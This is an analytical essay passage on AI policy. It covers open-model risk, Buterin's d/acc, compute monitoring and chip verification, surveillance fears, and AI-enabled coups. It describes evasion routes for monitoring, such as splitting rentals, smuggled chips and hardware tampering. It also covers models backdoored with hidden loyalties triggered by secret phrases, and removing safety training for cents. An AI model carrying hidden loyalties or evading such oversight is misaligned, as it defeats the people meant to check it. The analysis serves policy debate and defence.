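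Marginal risk also depends on what defenders do with the same technology. If a model doubles the number of attempted burglaries but also lets everyone buy an excellent lock, each attempt is less likely to succeed. The outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the technology, and how soon.

### Cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that two leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, similar to their general lag. During those months, defenders can use closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same abilities from open ones.

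The value of this head start depends on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose that defenders find all the relevant flaws on the first day, and that a steady share of the remaining vulnerable machines get fixed each month. This is how many would still be vulnerable when open models caught up:

| Time to fix half of the remaining machines | After four months | After seven months |
|---|---|---|
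| One month | 6% | 0.8% |
| Three months | 40% | 20% |
| Six months | 63% | 45% |

Phones and web browsers probably do better than the first row. Hospital scanners and factory controllers, which owners may leave unchanged for years, can do worse than the last row. With the same lag, one industry could have nearly all the time it needs and another almost none.

The table overstates the benefit of keeping the best models closed, because it assumes that every defender can use them and no attacker can. It also doesn't cover later models. AISI's estimate is for two models in one month, and a developer could publish a much stronger one the next month or stop publishing. Tests of cyber skill often leave out a security team that fights back, so a high score doesn't translate directly into successful break-ins.

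AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested Kimi K3 in July. According to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive skill, while the leading closed American models averaged 76.2%. The Argentine site also says K3's offensive skills were deliberately reduced. If so, part of the gap was Moonshot's choice, and another open developer might choose differently.

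Moonshot chose to leave advanced offensive cyber skills out of the training data for K3's successor, Kimi 3.1. Vitalik Buterin praised the decision because he considers limits on what a model can be used for much less serious than limits on who may use it, and he wants the world to have as much time as possible to check old code before the most powerful attacks arrive. The compromise is attractive because everyone gets the same model. But finding a hole to repair it takes nearly the same skill as finding one to exploit, so the omission also weakens the small defenders whom Naam wants to help. Someone with enough data and expertise could also train the missing skills back in.

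Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run. iProUP reports that he is betting about 90% of his net worth on AI not destroying the security of cryptocurrencies. He puts a lot of hope in *formal verification*, in which a programmer proves mathematically that a program does what its specification promises. AI makes such proofs much easier to write. Once a programmer has proved that a program never lets a stranger withdraw money, even an attacker with a better model can't find a flaw of that kind, though he can still trick the owner into handing over a password or exploit something the specification omits. Buterin's bet is good evidence that he is sincere, but an enormous amount of old software remains unverified.

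Some defences take years to put in place, whatever tools people have. In *AI #197*, a December 2026 issue of the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz passes on warnings about recent advances in cryptography from three US government bodies and from eight technology companies, which urged a rapid move to encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz hadn't yet studied the details, but he took the episode as a reminder that AI will gain abilities nobody has planned for, some of which might be terrifying if closed American models didn't have a large lead. Even a lead of a few months would help, though that is little time to replace encryption across the world.

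### Biological weapons

Having many defenders helps much less against a biological virus than against a software attack, because no one can publish an overnight fix for a weakness in the human immune system. Even if an AI designs a vaccine quickly, the vaccine takes time to reach people. One successful attacker could start an epidemic, so adding independent actors increases this danger even when nearly all of them are decent.

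Attackers also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Instructions don't provide manual dexterity or explain why a particular cell culture keeps dying. A model could still help diagnose such failures, and researchers have tried to measure how much difference that makes.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices practical laboratory tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models. The main measure was whether participants completed the core sequence of tasks, and 5.2% of the AI group did, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. That difference could easily be due to chance.

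This is better evidence than a quiz because people had to do the work themselves. It should lower estimates of how much the models of mid-2025 helped an ordinary beginner. But the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI, though this difference too could be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

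So few people finished the whole sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation, if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have had only about a 28% chance of finding a significant difference. The rate would have had to more than triple for that chance to reach 80%.

The trial also can't show what the models of late 2026 can do, or how much any model would help a trained biologist or a team with a year to work. It compared AI with the internet, so it didn't measure what an open model adds when closed ones are already available. Rare successes also matter more here than averages. Suppose ten people a year seriously try to cause an epidemic, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. On average, one would succeed every 10,000 years. If better models raised each person's chance to 1 in 1,000, one would succeed every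 century. Both probabilities are too small for any practical trial to measure directly.

AISI's estimate about cyber skills doesn't help with this question, because a model that is several months behind at breaking into computers may be closer, or further behind, at advising on laboratory work. Anyone who argues that wide access is safe, or that all open models ought to stay closed, would need separate evidence for computer security and for biology.

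### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin thinks people can deliberately shift the balance between attack and defence. In November 2023, a month after Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for unrestrained technology, Buterin (2023) agreed in *My techno-optimism* that delaying technology does enormous harm, and pointed to a century of rising life expectancy. But he thought direction mattered as well as speed, and that companies maximizing profit wouldn't automatically find the right one. He also polled people on three platforms about a technology too dangerous to release to everyone. They overwhelmingly preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly, whichever monopolist he named. People who answer Buterin's polls aren't a random sample, but the result suggests that someone can fear monopoly as much as Verdon does and still be willing to wait.

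Buterin calls the alternative d/acc, where the *d* stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. In a follow-up, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes it as building technology that makes defence easier without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks the two aims depend on each other. In his account, small free communities can survive where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, but people either fight constantly or submit to whoever is strong enough to protect them when attack is easy.

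On this basis, he criticizes accelerationists who want decentralization but don't think much about defence. He writes that they may avoid a dictatorship by the group they fear most, but as long as attacking is easier than defending, the world remains at risk of a catastrophe or of a protector who takes over permanently. A devastating attack would also be the best argument for the centralized control that effective accelerationists want to prevent.

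He illustrates d/acc with an imagined epidemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has caught earlier outbreaks, air filters are everywhere, and people carry cheap devices that detect the virus in a room. About 60% of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay home if they are infected, and the disease dies out within two months.

Some made-up numbers show why this could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and air filters halve that to 1.5. If 60% of people take precautions that prevent 60% of the infections they would otherwise pass on, the number falls to

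1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96

With the filters, each case leads to less than one new case, so the outbreak shrinks. Without them, each case would lead to 1.92 new cases, and the outbreak would keep growing. The filters work without anyone having to identify the attacker or decide who can use an AI model, but someone has to install millions of them beforehand, and there may not be time if strong AI arrives within a few years.

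Buterin found this objection from safety advocates the most convincing one he received. In response, he considered two measures that would slow the dangerous side of the technology. He prefers liability. Verdon would make the deployer pay, but Buterin starts with the user, who decides what the AI does. Since many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, he would also hold deployers and developers responsible. He admits that this might not work well for open models, but says the most powerful models will probably be closed. That was a reasonable forecast, but it doesn't address the hardest case, a powerful model that is open.

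His more original suggestion is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a disaster. Owners of data centres and laboratories would then have a strong reason to secure their machines, whichever model the attacker used. The rule would need limits, because it could ruin a small clinic over an attack that no clinic could have stopped.

If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Chips made for large data centres would need new electronic signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so officials couldn't exempt an army or a favoured company. Leading laboratories have increased their training compute about fourfold a year, so a 90% cut would return it to where it was roughly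 20 months earlier, and a 99% cut to where it was about 40 months earlier, although researchers would keep the better methods they had developed since.

Accelerationists can object that a switch able to turn off nearly all advanced AI is dangerous, since requiring three signatures gives each body a veto. If each had a 0.1% chance of wrongly refusing in any given week, the chance of at least one needless shutdown in a year would be about 14%. The scheme might also require governments to track chips. Buterin tries to limit the danger by exempting consumer hardware and treating the pause as temporary. He calls both measures stopgaps because he expects that whatever takes a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years.

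In *Balance of power*, a December 2025 essay, he connects d/acc more closely with the fear of concentrated power. He worries about large governments, large companies and large mobs, and wants deliberate efforts to spread technology, including by building products that work with a dominant company's platform without its permission. But spreading power also gives more people the means to cause a disaster, and he sees defensive technology as the way to make a world of many powerful actors survivable.

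### Whether anyone can steer

Verdon and Buterin debated on 25 March 2026 with Eddy Lazzarin, chief technology officer of a16z crypto, and Shaw Walters, founder of the AI company Eliza Labs. When a16z rebroadcast the debate in April, its *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) presented it as a dispute about whether AI progress can or should be steered. Verdon and Buterin both fear concentrated power and like open source, so their disagreement is probably about steering.

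Verdon's doubts about steering technology follow from the 2022 notes, since officials who can't predict society will often speed up the wrong technologies. He trusts the market to choose them instead. Buterin had explained his position in a post the month before the debate. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) quotes him as wanting to choose "a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration".

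Buterin has a good economic reason to doubt that markets will supply enough defence. An office owner who filters the air also protects the families of the people who work there, but those families pay her nothing. A programmer who secures free software can protect millions of strangers. People therefore buy less protection than would be best for everyone, even if each chooses sensibly. In Verdon's market, a company would profit from a model that doesn't embarrass its customers, but nobody would necessarily profit from making a city resistant to epidemics.

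Verdon's worry about officials still applies to whoever hands out the money. Buterin shares the worry and has spent years on ways to fund such projects without a planner. In *quadratic funding*, many people make small donations and a common fund adds to them, so that in the simplest version a project receives

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

where each *c* is one person's donation. A hundred people who give $1 each direct $10,000 to a project, while one person who gives $100 directs only $100. Wide support therefore counts for much more than one rich backer. Buterin concedes that this can become a popularity contest in which nobody funds the dull software that everything else depends on. His latest scheme asks jurors which of two projects contributed more to a result, and uses competing AI models to extend their answers to thousands of other comparisons. These methods do steer technology without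 a ministry, but so far they have mostly funded projects around cryptocurrency, which is a long way from paying for clean air in every school.

Verdon and Buterin may also differ about how much a small lead matters. Verdon expects steady exponential growth, which would keep rivals close. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin described a worst case in which one developer finds a sudden improvement, such as a hundredfold gain in computing power, uses it to make all the other improvements before anyone else, and takes over. In that case, an open model a few months behind would not protect anyone, and defences would help only if people had already built them.

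Buterin is just as suspicious of the opposite plan, in which careful laboratories race ahead and keep their models closed. The blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of it in November 2026. In his version, companies that care about safety would build the longest lead they could, pause just before AI became truly dangerous, make one system safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals caught up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) objects that this is functionally the same as a nationalist plan to win the race, since both start from the belief that "we are the good guys". He borrows an idea from one of Alexander's older essays, that people should prefer weapons that work better for those who are right, as logical argument does, whereas racing works equally well for anyone convinced they are right.

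Buterin claims only medium confidence in this. But his objection to restricted access points to a real weakness, because a lead of several months protects the public only if the company that holds it behaves well. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also suggests physically dividing a powerful model's weights among several jurisdictions, so that no single organization holds the whole set. That would make theft and unilateral release harder without requiring trust in one company, though people everywhere else would still depend on those jurisdictions for access.

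## Whether AI safety rules require surveillance

Any limit on who may build a dangerous technology works only if someone notices when people break it. Effective accelerationists fear that enforcing such limits on AI would require mass surveillance. If anyone with enough computers could build a dangerous AI, a government could prevent it only by watching what everyone does with their computers. Verdon made a mild version of this charge when he described Biden's executive order as a step towards a register of everybody's chips. Whether the charge is fair depends on how many computers it takes to build a dangerous AI and how quickly that number falls.

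### Bostrom's urn

The 2019 paper that frightened bayeslord, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is still the best evidence for the charge, because Bostrom reasons from a fear of catastrophe all the way to mass surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. Physicists couldn't have kept that secret for long, and no government could have confiscated all the glass and metal.

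Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world in which:

- states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose
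- countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital interests are at stake
- people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If the police stopped 99% of them, 80 would still succeed. Since nobody can pick out the 8,000 in advance, the police would have to watch everybody very closely.

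Bostrom describes what this might look like in a thought experiment called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to the cloud. AI programs classify what the wearer is doing, and if something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's output.

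Bostrom doesn't recommend building the panopticon. He considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it's false. He also doesn't say whether the benefits of mass surveillance and global government would outweigh the harms. The harms he lists include despots who can no longer be overthrown and a world government that becomes a single point of failure, which is close to what Jezos and bayeslord wrote about root nodes. In a forum discussion, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, an early reader predicted that people would report the panopticon as a policy recommendation. A commenter on the critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accused its writer of roughly this mistake. The writer admitted to some sloppy language and agreed that Bostrom gives one reason in favour of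 such a system but leaves the overall balance open.

Still, bayeslord had grounds for alarm. Bostrom calls the hypothesis a "considerable reason" for bringing about comprehensive surveillance and global governance. A black ball might come with only days of warning, so he suggests governments could build the system beforehand and leave it mostly unused. He admits this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", but thinks some increase in the risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

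But the panopticon is a remedy for weapons that anyone can make from household materials. Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligence as a different kind of danger, which comes from the incentives of a few powerful actors. He is unsure that domestic surveillance would help with such dangers and thinks it could easily make them worse. He looks instead to agreements between states, with inspections. He also advises starting with partial measures in the most dangerous fields. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, rather than anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it.

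### Buildings that nobody can hide

Most safety advocates who want monitoring have something like those DNA companies in mind. At the chip speed assumed earlier, training a frontier model with 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days takes about 320,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, the data centre needs about 450 megawatts, roughly what 370,000 American homes use. The electricity company knows about a customer that large, and the site is visible in satellite pictures.

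The chip bottleneck that worries Verdon makes narrow monitoring possible. Because so few companies make the chips, a government can find out who is training frontier models without looking inside anybody's home. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, quotes Sastry and colleagues, who call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". By "excludable" they mean that suppliers can keep people from getting it.

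Some safety advocates want much more than narrow monitoring. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in *Time* that a six-month pause was far too little. He demands, in the passage reproduced in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that governments shut down all large computing clusters and cap training compute, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms improve and making no exceptions for militaries. He also wants governments to track all GPUs. His most notorious demand is in the headline of a DatacenterDynamics article, *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*. His targets were data centres and the countries that host them, but tracking all GPUs would, taken literally, include the graphics cards in gaming computers.

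Under MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), member states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of what a frontier model takes today. Anyone who wanted to use more than 10²² FLOP would have to get approval and accept monitoring. States would track new chips, and inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to them.

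At the chip rental prices used earlier, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million and 10²² costs about $14,000. Three or four chips could do the smaller run in 90 days, and many university groups, small startups and amateurs with savings could afford it. The accelerationists' charge is broadly right about this proposal, although its inspectors would examine chips and training runs and have no reason to put cameras in anyone's home.

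Whether such measures are worth it depends mostly on how likely one thinks disaster is. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* warned of "GPU imperialism" and thought his objections were probably mainstream within e/acc. Another replied that almost everyone would find Yudkowsky's proposals deranged at a risk of about 1% and support them at a risk over 50%.

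### What an overseer would see

Proposals for monitoring differ a good deal in what they reveal:

| Measure | What the overseer learns | Who is affected | How someone might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | The size of the run, test results, security measures | Developers above a threshold | Failing to report |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Who is renting, how many chips, for how long | Large customers | Splitting the work between providers |
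| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Owners of data-centre chips | Using older or smuggled chips |
| Usage records | How much computing a chip has done | Owners of data-centre chips | Using older or smuggled chips |
| Proofs of compliance | Whether a training run stayed within a limit | Owners of data-centre chips | Tampering with the hardware |

Reports are the least intrusive of these measures, and California and New York require almost nothing else. A report describes a company's model and its tests, and officials learn nothing about the people who use the model.

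Cloud providers could check their customers much as banks do. A provider already knows how many chips a customer rents and who pays the bill, so it could ask for proof of identity above a certain amount and tell the government about very large orders. Neither step requires reading the customer's data. However, a customer could avoid these checks by renting a tenth of the chips from each of ten providers. Training across distant sites is slower, because the chips constantly exchange results, but it is possible. Catching this would require combining the records of all the providers, including those of many customers who had done nothing unusual.

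A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner, so a chip in Beijing can't pass for one in Texas.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues for closing off the development of superintelligence, goes further. Under its plan, the custodians of computing hardware would tell a national agency and an international one how much computing they do. Later, the hardware would send reports directly to the international agency. That agency could agree on binding limits with its member states and lower those limits as algorithms improved.

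Engineers are also working on ways to prove that a company has kept to a limit without revealing anything else. Gomes describes a proposal called FlexHEG, which would put a second processor beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case. This processor would check the chip's activity against agreed rules, and many of these processors together could confirm that a model took less than a certain amount of compute. The inspector wouldn't see the data, the weights or the design. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove mathematically that a statement about a computation is true without showing the computation.

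None of this is ready for frontier models. Gomes says that proving how much compute a large run used is still a research problem, and that most secure computing today relies on ordinary processors, which were about a twelfth as fast as GPUs in one set of tests. Chips already in use would run for years with few or no such guarantees.

### Who controls the controls

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants hardware checks instead of restrictions on open models. He argues that restrictions push people towards places where nobody is watching. In one case, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than two months. He also cites a survey in which 69% of cybersecurity leaders knew or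 suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This is weaker evidence, since someone who uses a banned chatbot to write emails isn't trying to build a dangerous AI.

He proposes that chips keep signed records of large training runs and check in regularly with an authority. A chip that missed its check-in would lose some of its abilities without shutting down completely. He would also tie the most capable models to approved machines to prevent unauthorised copying. He says these rules wouldn't restrict how people deploy models, but the last one seems incompatible with open frontier models, because anyone who downloaded the weights could run them only where the authority allowed.

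Gomes takes seriously the danger that governments could abuse controls on chips to watch legitimate research, hold back a favoured company's competitors or deny computing power to political opponents. He cites Vipra's argument that surveillance tools tend to spread beyond their original purpose, which makes such abuse likely. He also cites Heim's point that even allied countries might refuse to buy chips that somebody else can switch off.

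Gomes would require several parties to approve any shutdown, as Buterin would for his weekly signatures. Outsiders could inspect a log of every action, civil society groups would have a formal role in oversight, and the rules would expire unless governments renewed them. These precautions are sensible, but a government that ignores its courts could also ignore the log.

Recording how much computing a company does is much less dangerous than giving officials the power to shut it off remotely. The records could reveal trade secrets, but officials couldn't use them to stop the computing directly. Governments that want early warning of dangerous training runs could require the records without requiring a remote shutoff. If they found a violation, they would then have to go to court or send inspectors, which is slower and more public than a remote shutoff.

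### When the threshold keeps falling

The best argument against narrow monitoring is that it may not stay narrow. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, the time until a capability needs only a tenth as much compute is

*t* = log 10 / log *r*

If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years. If it improves sixfold, that takes about 1.3 years. Continuing at the same rates gives:

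| Compute needed for the same capability | If efficiency triples yearly | If it improves sixfold yearly | Today's chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | now | now | 32,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 3,200 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 320 |
| 10²² FLOP | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 3 |

If a dangerous capability stays equally dangerous over time, officials who want to control it have to watch a few laboratories at first, then hundreds of companies, and eventually anyone who owns a few good chips. Better chips would speed up this spread of monitoring. Older chips without monitoring hardware would also become more useful to someone trying to avoid detection, because developing the capability would take fewer of them.

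Nobody knows the rate precisely. Ho and colleagues published estimates of this order in December 2025, with wide uncertainty. In 2024, Ho and others estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months. At those rates, a tenfold fall could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years. Progress may not continue at its past rate, and some improvements may help large training runs much more than small ones.

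MIRI's draft would restrict research into better algorithms, because the threshold can stay where it is if nobody improves them. But algorithms are ideas, which inspectors can't find by measuring how much electricity a building uses, so the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this restriction. Governments would then be watching scientists and their work, which is much closer to what accelerationists fear than counting chips is.

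Published weights are a separate problem, because someone who downloads a dangerous model doesn't need to train one. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. No cloud provider would notice a job that small. To prevent such jobs once the weights were public, a government would have to look at what people run on their own machines.

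Safety advocates can respond that monitoring gives people time to prepare. Suppose officials monitor only runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At the rates in the table, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would stay above that threshold for 2.6 to 4.2 years. People could use that time to repair software and install the kind of defences Buterin wants, then let the capability spread. This works if a defence is possible and people build it in time, but if no defence is possible, the delay only postpones the choice between surveillance and disaster.

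Governments could also regulate what people do with AI, as Howard proposed, and guard the materials that an attacker would need. Someone who wants to make a virus has to obtain DNA, however good their AI model is. Companies that make DNA to order can check each customer's orders, so officials would watch a few unusual purchases and leave AI users alone. This helps much less against an attack that needs only a computer, or against an AI that its own developer can't control.

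The remaining choice is to accept that dangerous capabilities will spread and trust that defenders will cope. Most accelerationists seem to prefer this, and they are probably right about many capabilities, because the harm is limited and recoverable. It is a much bigger gamble for anything like Bostrom's black ball. Preventing such a technology forever, while it gets cheaper every year and no defence appears, would require something close to the panopticon. No American law passed so far attempts that.

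### Approval as a route to censorship

On the All-In podcast of 7 November 2026, four days after the Democrats won Congress, David Sacks predicted "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence". According to Freedom Bunker, which quotes him, he expected Congress to create a federal department of AI that would have to approve every frontier model. Its officials would give each company notes to address before it could release a model. Sacks thought the notes would be about disinformation and "dissonant thought", the subjects on which officials had pressed social media companies during the COVID pandemic.

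This is a plausible account of how approval could go wrong. Officials wouldn't need to order censorship. If a laboratory expects to earn $200 million a month from a new model, a three-month delay for more questions would cost it $600 million, so it would be cheaper to make the model more cautious about whatever subject had annoyed the department. Users wouldn't see the notes or know which answers had changed. The pandemic is also a fair precedent for the motive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told a congressional committee in September 2025 that the Biden administration's pressure over content had been "unacceptable and wrong".

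However, the Biden administration applied that pressure without a licensing agency. The Trump administration had no AI safety law either when it forced Anthropic to suspend its best models in June 2026. The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Anthropic says it received about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. Access returned once the Commerce Secretary said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" one of the models. Officials were, in effect, already approving a model under national security powers. Sacks had made the administration's case for the action.

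A law could make this kind of abuse harder by listing the dangers that officials may consider. An official who may block a model only for its ability to help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks has no legal reason to ask about its politics. The law could also require officials to give written reasons and let companies appeal to a judge. According to Freedom Bunker, the senators negotiating a bipartisan bill before the election wanted companies to be able to challenge a decision in federal court. Michigan's newly elected senator, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned for an agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown, which is closer to Sacks's department. Whether that agency could become a censor would depend on the grounds on which Congress let it act.

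Sacks explains the censorship much better than the surveillance. A department that reviewed models before release would learn about those models, but none of the steps he described involve watching citizens.

He made a stronger case about surveillance in June, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. LatestLY's *AI Won't Just Moderate Posts, It Will Curate Reality* (2026) reports his warning that government control of AI could lead to a Chinese-style social credit system. Owners can have access to a company's data, and AI companies have a lot of data about their users. But Sanders wanted the stake to share the profits, and a safety regulator doesn't need to own part of the companies it regulates.

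### Surveillance that needs no safety law

AI makes mass surveillance much cheaper, whether or not anyone passes a safety law, because it is removing the labour cost that used to protect people from it. Suppose a government records an hour of phone calls a day from each of 100 million people. Paying listeners $20 an hour would cost $2 billion a day, which no government could afford for long. An hour of talk is about 12,000 tokens of text, which a model that charges $3 per million tokens could read for about four cents. Covering the whole population would then cost around $4 million a day, plus the cost of transcription.

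The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 showed how little US law restrains AI-assisted surveillance. The department wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful use cases" of their products. Platformer pointed out that no regulation sets standards for such surveillance, so these terms would permit almost anything. A speaker at a Hoover Institution discussion noted that lawful uses could include what most people would call mass surveillance. Anthropic sued the government.

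The dispute is awkward for both sides of the argument about open models. Anthropic could object because it controlled its own models, whereas a police force that downloads an open model can use it to search everyone's messages without a supplier's consent. But any safety rule that moved people from models on their own machines to models on a company's servers would, even without inspectors, let the company or an official with a court order read more private conversations. This may be the most realistic way for safety rules to increase surveillance.

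Rules on surveillance would address these dangers more directly than blocking safety laws would. McQue (2026) reports in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* that Representative Yvette Clarke of New York wants to regulate how AI companies use people's data. Such a law would be a form of AI regulation that could leave companies with less information to hand over. Congress would still have to decide separately what the police and the Pentagon may do with the data they already have.

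## How safety advocates propose to prevent a monopoly on AI power

Safety advocates, too, worry about cheap mass surveillance, and many consider a monopoly on AI power one of the technology's main dangers. They disagree about how to prevent a monopoly. Some have wanted a single project to build the most advanced AI, while others think such a project would itself be a monopoly.

Dario Amodei, the head of a leading AI laboratory, said in a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, reports that when the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." Amodei used this concentration of power to argue for regulation, though an accelerationist would see it as a reason to publish model weights.

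### How a few people could take over a country

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed account of how someone might seize power with AI. Published by Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, it describes three risk factors that could threaten even established democracies.

One danger is a workforce of AIs loyal to one person. A coup has always needed the help of many people, any of whom might refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow had tanks in the streets, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Suppose a plot needs 500 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that all of them stay quiet is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance rises to about 90%.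 Real officers don't decide independently, since many wait to see who is winning, but a leader who can replace them with obedient machines no longer needs their cooperation.

The second is hidden loyalty. The head of a laboratory, or an employee with enough access, could train a model that behaves well in every test but secretly serves one person. Its copies might later run military equipment or government offices. Testing alone may not reveal this. If one prompt in a million triggers the hidden behaviour, an auditor who tries 100,000 random prompts has about a 10% chance of finding it. If the trigger is a long secret phrase, the chance is practically zero. An auditor who can also inspect the training data and the record of who changed the model has a much better chance.

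The third is exclusive access to capabilities that would help with a coup, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. A laboratory's staff can use its best model for months before anyone outside knows what it can do. If that model also speeds up research, a small group could gain a large advantage in that time.

Davidson and colleagues want laboratories to write and enforce rules against using their AI for a coup, have their systems audited for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. Using several suppliers would decentralize control within the state, since a plotter could no longer take over the army's AI by corrupting one company.

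Rules against helping with a coup would let AI models refuse unlawful orders, much as soldiers can. Safety advocates have to design these rules carefully, because they also want people to be able to correct and switch off an AI that has gone wrong. A model could refuse an order and still accept being shut down. But it might misjudge a constitutional crisis in which both sides claim to be the lawful government.

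Open models would help prevent exclusive access, since a parliament, a newspaper and an opposition party could all have models close to the best. But open weights also make a loyal AI workforce easier to build, because a general who downloads a model can train away its refusals without asking a supplier. He would still need enough chips to run it at scale, which governments have and most of their opponents don't.

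### When nobody seizes anything

People might also lose control without a coup or an AI revolt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. People can buy things because they are paid to do useful work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, most people lose the income that gives their preferences any weight in the market.

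Governments educated their people and gave them political rights partly because they needed taxpayers, skilled workers and willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live mainly on oil or similar income and have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might come to resemble these states. If AI also staffed its police and drafted its laws, it would depend even less on public cooperation, though elections might continue as before.

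Competition would drive this process. Suppose companies under close human direction make up 90% of an economy and grow by 5% a year, while companies that leave nearly everything to AI make up 10% and grow by 15%. If those rates held, the human-directed share would fall to 48% after 25 years and 9% after 50. The human-directed companies would by then be more than eleven times their original size, so the people in them might not notice a problem. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer afford basic necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

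This is a serious problem for the belief that decentralization is enough. Thousands of rival companies with open models could produce the same result, perhaps faster, because each would lose customers if it waited. Verdon's assurance that people will select only useful AIs holds only while people have most of the money and make most of the decisions.

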